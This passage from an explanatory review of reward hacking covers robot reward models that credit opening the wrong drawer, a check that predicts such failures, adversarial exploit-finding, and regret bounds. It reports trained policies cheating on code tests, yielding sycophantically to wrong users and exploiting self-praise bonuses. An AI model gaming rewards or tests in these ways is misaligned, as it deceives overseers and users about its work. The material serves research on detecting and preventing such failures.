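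The rewards came from vision models that compare camera images with the written instruction. The main one, Robometer, takes eight frames and outputs the probability that the robot succeeded. RoboReward-8B gives a score from 1 to 5. Each training run used 5,040 executions. Luo and colleagues measured the results from the simulator's record of object positions, which the reward models did not receive.

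Developers commonly trust a reward model if it scores successes higher than failures and task success rises during training. Robometer passed both tests on the drawer task. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training instead on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

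The effect also appeared on a real robot, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure.

Robometer's overall accuracy hid its poor performance on wrong-object failures. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures in the sample were cases where the robot usually made little progress, and for those the figure is 91%. For the 72 wrong-object failures it is 54%, barely above chance. Robometer seems to detect that a drawer has opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to executions that had opened the middle one.

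### Why a score above the average predicts growth

The check has four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Run the reward model on all of them to get their scores.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with.

The reasoning starts from a common training objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises

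E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The term E_π[r] is the average reward under π. The other term penalizes moving away from the initial policy π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the executions τ that π produces, so it is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π often does things that π₀ rarely did. A large β makes the penalty strong and the optimization weak.

The best policy for this objective is the exponential tilt

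π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The policy has no influence on β log Z, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_β.

The tilt therefore multiplies the share of any class of executions, c, by the class's average of e^{r/β} divided by the overall average of e^{r/β}. When β is large, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, so

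new share / old share ≈ 1 + (E[r | c] − E[r])/β.

Here E[r | c] is the class's average score and E[r] is the average score of all executions, both under the initial policy. A class grows if its average is above the overall average, even if another class scores higher. On the drawer task, Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Successes and wrong-object failures should therefore both become more common, and the other failures less common. With β = 2, the approximation raises wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 16.1% of executions.

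Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

The stacking task needs a different comparison. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the red and near-red cubes barely changes which position it picks from. If training changes that preference, the policy replaces target stacks with decoy stacks, so Luo and colleagues compared decoy stacks only with target stacks.

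### Nine predictions

In the table, "compared with" is the average score of the competing executions. The last column shows how much more the wrong-object rate rose, in percentage points, than it did with a true reward from the simulator. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the two marked with asterisks afterward.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Compared with | Predicted growth | Wrong-object rate | Excess |
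|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes* | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% | 9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, another initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes* | 17% → 20% | 5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% | 68.8 |
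| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were right. The stacking results are the most convincing, because swapping two cubes cut wrong-object stacks from 69% to none. Robometer gives higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot stacks, so training favours the decoy only when the decoy is in that position. Adding the blue decoy also reversed the outcome, because Robometer gives blue stacks low scores and the policy has to settle on one position for both colours.

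The result of the check depends on the comparison group. If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all executions, which averaged 0.34 and 0.30 in the two harmless placements, they would have raised two false alarms. Comparing wrong-drawer executions with successes only would have missed the fault in the first row. Someone therefore has to use the initial policy's behaviour to work out which outcomes training could replace with which others.

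The check took between 120 and 512 executions, or about 2% to 10% of one training run. A simulator can label the executions automatically, and for a real robot, a person can label them from the videos.

The repaired reward in the table removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each execution, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the frames and passes them to Robometer. In the stacking placement with the fault, training on this reward raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated decoy stacks. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut success on the drawer task from 88 to 25 of 512 executions, because nearly all successful executions also nudge another drawer.

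### What the check can miss

The prediction is weaker than a proof about the reward network, partly because the tilt only changes how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training can also create new ones. The prediction can also miss rare behaviours, since one that occurs once in 1,000 executions has about a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512. The developer also has to know which kind of failure to label. Wrong-object failures were easy to find in these studies because they already made up between 14% and 20% of executions.

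The comparison of averages is also exact only for weak optimization. Suppose 90% of a policy's wrong-object executions score 0 and the other 10% score 1, while everything else it does scores 0.2. The wrong-object average is 0.1, so the reward passes the check. At β = 1, the tilt makes these failures slightly rarer. But below about β = 0.67, it increases the weight of the executions that score 1 so much that wrong-object failures become more common overall.

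Luo and colleagues saw the effects of strong optimization in a smaller experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the drawer policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that a developer watching the success rate would have noticed. The full tilt formula, with β fitted to the reward each run reached, tracked the results well across 26 settings of this kind, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures. But fitting β requires a result from training, so a developer can't do it in advance.

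*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) attempts a fuller forecast by approximating the policy that a new reward would produce. It combines models already trained on other rewards, with weights fitted to a small set of scored samples. The forecast can fail without warning if a rare exploit is missing from those samples.

### Training an attacker first

A developer can train another policy to find behaviour that the initial policy doesn't show. Beigi and colleagues do this in two stages. In the first, they hold the reward model fixed and train a language model, the Hacker, to get high rewards from it. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker gets more reward when the Auditor gives its answers a high probability, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's latest exploits.

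The activations contain information that the final score does not contain. In a comparison of 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all chosen for their high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the real policy, multiplying each reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power. With a power of 2, an answer the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps about 4%. The method assumes positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero would make an exploit more attractive. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

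| Fault | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The model trained with the Auditor was almost as helpful as the one with ordinary training, scoring 78.6 compared with 79.2. But it still cheated on code tests nearly five times as often as before training. The Auditor was also much less effective on unfamiliar kinds of exploit. When trained only on code cheating, it was barely better than chance at telling genuine answers from exploits involving the other two faults. When trained on only one of those faults, it was barely better than chance at detecting code cheating.

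This method trains the Hacker on the reward under test, so it isn't a static check. Training takes far more compute than scoring a few hundred executions, but the Hacker can discover exploits that no sample from the initial policy contains. As with the searches for grader exploits, failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

### Small average errors and large regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examined what this error can guarantee. They measured harm by regret, the difference in true return between the best policy and the one training produces.

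They show that, for any fixed data distribution that gives every action in every state some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But however small the error, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. This can happen when a bad policy relies on actions that the data rarely contain.

Suppose a robot can choose between a good action, with a true reward of 1, and a bad action, with a true reward of 0. The bad action makes up 1% of the data. The learned reward is correct for the good action but is 2 for the bad one. Its average error on the data is only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always picks the bad action. That policy's regret is 1, the largest possible.

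For this dataset, an average error below 0.01 would be safe. The reward model can rank the bad action at least as high as the good one only if its errors on the two actions add up to at least 1, and a total error of 1 adds 0.01 to the average even if it all falls on the rarer action. But if the bad action made up one in a million examples, the same faulty reward would have an average error of 0.000002. A developer therefore can't tell whether an average error is small enough without knowing how rare the worst actions are in the data.

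Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when training penalizes moving away from the initial policy. In the example, if the initial policy picks the bad action 1% of the time, then by the tilt formula training raises this to 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a version of this example with many bad outputs. They prove that the regret, including the penalty, is at most

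(1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward's error on the labelled data.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the policies that training could produce and its probability in the labelled data. At β = 0.1 it is about 100 here, because the bad action makes up 1% of the data but nearly all of the policy's behaviour.

They therefore recommend that people label outputs sampled from a distribution that also covers what optimisation would favour. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting an automated judge with such labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on the initial model's outputs did not. But their sampling methods either start from a model already optimised against the faulty judge or train a model to produce the samples, so this repair also requires more than a static check.

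Better coverage doesn't help if the judgments measure the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward learned from judgments that mix up what is good in itself with what is useful for getting it. The reward that best fits these judgments can equal the value function, which measures how much reward an optimal policy can still get from each state. In the paper's example, a policy that maximises this learned reward gets an average true reward of −1 per step, although a positive average is possible.

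### Over-optimization in current reward models

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how performance changes as optimizing a learned reward moves a policy further from its starting point. They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The true reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell.

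Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

In tests with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Letting the policy move further than the data supports adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimization.

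According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback during training slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

The damage from an inaccurate reward depends on which behaviours its errors favour, as with faulty graders. Adding the same constant to every score, an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), does no harm.

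In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers and added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the model in training learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus fell or stagnated. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

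The exploits appeared sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On one set of instruction-following tasks, exploitation of the favoured words, which were slightly more common in good answers, began at step 116, while exploitation of self-praise, which was less common in good answers, began at step 478. This fits the tilt argument, since answers with a feature that is common in good answers tend to earn the reward for being good as well as the bonus. Wang and colleagues measured the association over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began, but a developer could estimate it from the initial model's answers.
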